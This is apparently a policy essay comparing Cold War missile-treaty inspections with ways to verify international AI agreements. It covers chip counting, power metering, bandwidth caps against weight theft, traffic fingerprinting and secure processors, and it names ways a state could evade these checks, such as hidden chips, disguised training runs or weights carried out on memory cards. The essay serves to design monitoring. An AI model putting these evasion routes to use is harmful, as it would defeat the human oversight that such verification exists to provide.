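Under the INF Treaty, each government opened a plant on its own territory to the other's inspectors. The United States and China could not do the same for most AI chips, because they would need the cooperation of Taiwan for processors, South Korea for much of the memory and the Netherlands for chipmaking machines.

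Taiwan would be the hardest case. China claims the island as its own territory, so Chinese inspectors at a TSMC plant would raise questions about sovereignty. Inspectors from an international agency might be more acceptable, but China and the United States would then have to trust the agency's count of chips.

Taiwan might have to admit inspectors under an agreement that two other governments had negotiated. This would probably be harder to arrange than monitoring at Pavlograd, where there was a dispute over how long American inspectors could stay even though Ukraine was a party to START I.

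Reciprocity, which helped protect the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna, would also be weaker. South Korea or Taiwan might host foreign inspectors without sending any abroad, and would probably want something else in return, such as guaranteed chip sales.

### What a guard outside a data centre could see

The American defence policy institute NIPP (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a type of weapon that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is useful for almost everything and that countries are really competing over the inputs: computing power, chip factories and skilled people. This is a weak objection to monitoring chip factories, since chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them, but a better one to monitoring data centres, where the same chips can do lawful or forbidden work.

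A banned missile was of little military use until it left Votkinsk through the gate. A data centre, however, could train and use a forbidden model without sending out anything a guard could recognise, so even perfect monitoring of the gate would show inspectors where the chips were but could still miss the violation.

Guards at a data centre would also have to check both what enters and what leaves. The Americans at Votkinsk cared about what came out, but a data centre's operator could break an agreement by bringing in undeclared chips. Checking both should be manageable, since a finished data centre moves far less equipment than a factory. Under the draft agreement, broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, so nobody could remove working chips as scrap.

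Monitors would also have to account for chips outside declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips. The group looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Like missiles that left Votkinsk before the Americans arrived, these chips left the factory before any monitoring began. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones.

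Chips could also be hidden inside a declared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking that data centres have no secret rooms, which inspectors could not do from outside the fence.

Monitoring from outside works best when a data centre is supposed to be switched off. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so an inspector with a meter on the power lines could tell whether most of them were running, provided there was no hidden generator. The draft agreement would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A data centre that is allowed to run is much harder to check. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably disguise forbidden training so that power readings alone would not reveal it.

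Even inspectors with full access would need to know what to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make this argument in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* by comparing AI with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. They write that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart with a physical measurement that experts on both sides could check, but that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

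They describe the missiles as externally identical and different only in their warheads. That roughly fits the neutron test at missile bases but leaves out the extra stage and the longer second stage that inspectors at Votkinsk looked for. Their main point still holds. The usual answer is to limit the computation used in training, which is at least measurable. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets less reliable as developers learn to train better models with less of it.

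### A model that fits in a pocket

Suppose that a monitored data centre holds a model with a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each takes one byte to store, then

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or about one terabyte.

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a one-terabyte model, and anyone who carried it past the inspectors could run the model on unmonitored chips. Someone could also send the file by cable. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second, or a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

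Inspectors could limit how much data leaves a data centre, but it must still send answers to its customers. Suppose a million people are using the model at once and each receives 50 short pieces of text a second, at four bytes each. That adds up to 1.6 gigabits a second. If someone disguised stolen weights as 1 percent of this traffic, the whole model would leak in less than six days. With the same share of traffic, leaking it from a smaller data centre with a thousand users would take about 16 years, so a limit on outgoing data could be very effective there.

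Scher and Thiergart propose a similar limit for a different purpose. Chips that train a model together must exchange much more data than chips that only run a trained model. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run trained models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not the code. Better methods of training across slow connections would make the limit less effective.

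*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes something closer to a portal for data, a device on the network connections that would capture and process all the traffic in and out of a group of AI chips so that both sides could use the record later. The paper mentions START as one kind of treaty that a future AI agreement might imitate. Someone would still have to work out from the record what the chips had been doing, and the device would not detect data that an employee carried out on a memory card.

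The draft agreement forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility. It would have to apply a similar rule to everyone who worked there to prevent models from being taken out.

### How a check could expose secrets

Inspectors face a harder version of the Cargoscan problem once they need to know what the chips are doing. Limiting the X-ray image to two narrow strips worked because the inspectors needed only a few measurements, which they could get without seeing the middle of the missile. A change in procedures then settled the remaining Soviet doubts.

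The total amount of computation in a training run is also a single number, but no instrument measures it directly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. Daley writes that inspectors might check whether a run had stayed below the limit by asking how many chips a data centre had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were working on. The answers could also show how quickly a country could expand its computing power, which sites did secret military work and how a leading company trained its models.

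In the most thorough check, a developer would give inspectors saved copies of a model from different points in its training, along with the data and settings, and the inspectors would repeat short sections of the training to see whether they got the same result. Scher and Thiergart think this could verify practically any property of a training run. For the same reason, it would expose more than any other check, like letting the Americans X-ray the entire missile. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but estimate that building one could take up to six years.

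*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies an idea from arms control, the trade-off between transparency and security, to outside audits of AI developers.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that some measurements used to inspect nuclear warheads contain so much information that it is difficult to prove they reveal no secrets. It proposes removing the digital equipment that both sides would otherwise have to authenticate. Soviet officials, who worried about Cargoscan's magnetic tapes, might have liked that approach. It is hard to see how anyone could apply it to AI, because what inspectors would need to check is itself digital.

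Daley adds that better analysis makes the problem worse, because records that look harmless today might reveal a laboratory's schedule to a future AI system, especially one that could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. Cargoscan, by contrast, never imaged the middle of the missile, so no later improvement in analysis could reveal it.

He expects a government that fears spying to provide less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying further. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

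This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on an AI agreement. The Cargoscan dispute is a partial counterexample, since the two governments settled it despite the treaty's critics in Washington. But they already had a treaty, and Daley is more concerned with whether governments could reach an agreement at all.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The radiation detectors that checked where Cargoscan's beam had gone were a simple version of this. For AI, he points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a government determined to learn more.

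*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI system examine confidential material in a protected part of a computer and issue a signed finding without revealing the material. In tests on computer code, the system correctly distinguished projects that met the requirements from those that did not. An inspector could use a similar system to check whether a training run had followed the rules. But both countries would have to trust the system's judgement and the hardware protecting it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-funded government.

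A secure processor attached to each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the work the owner had declared. The processor would sit inside a case that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But China would have good reason to suspect a device designed by an American company, and the United States would be equally suspicious of a Chinese one. Each side would want to examine the device closely, as Soviet officials examined American equipment before it was used at Votkinsk.

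Daley therefore wants scientists, chip makers and government agencies to test possible systems together before negotiators settle their positions. They would measure what each system could detect, how quickly it could do so and what information it leaked. He cites as a precedent an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests. Many of their methods later became part of a treaty. He thinks AI is changing too fast to take that long and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. Monitors would also need to report faster than at Votkinsk, where a monthly report was soon enough, because a data centre could finish training a forbidden model and copy it elsewhere within a month.
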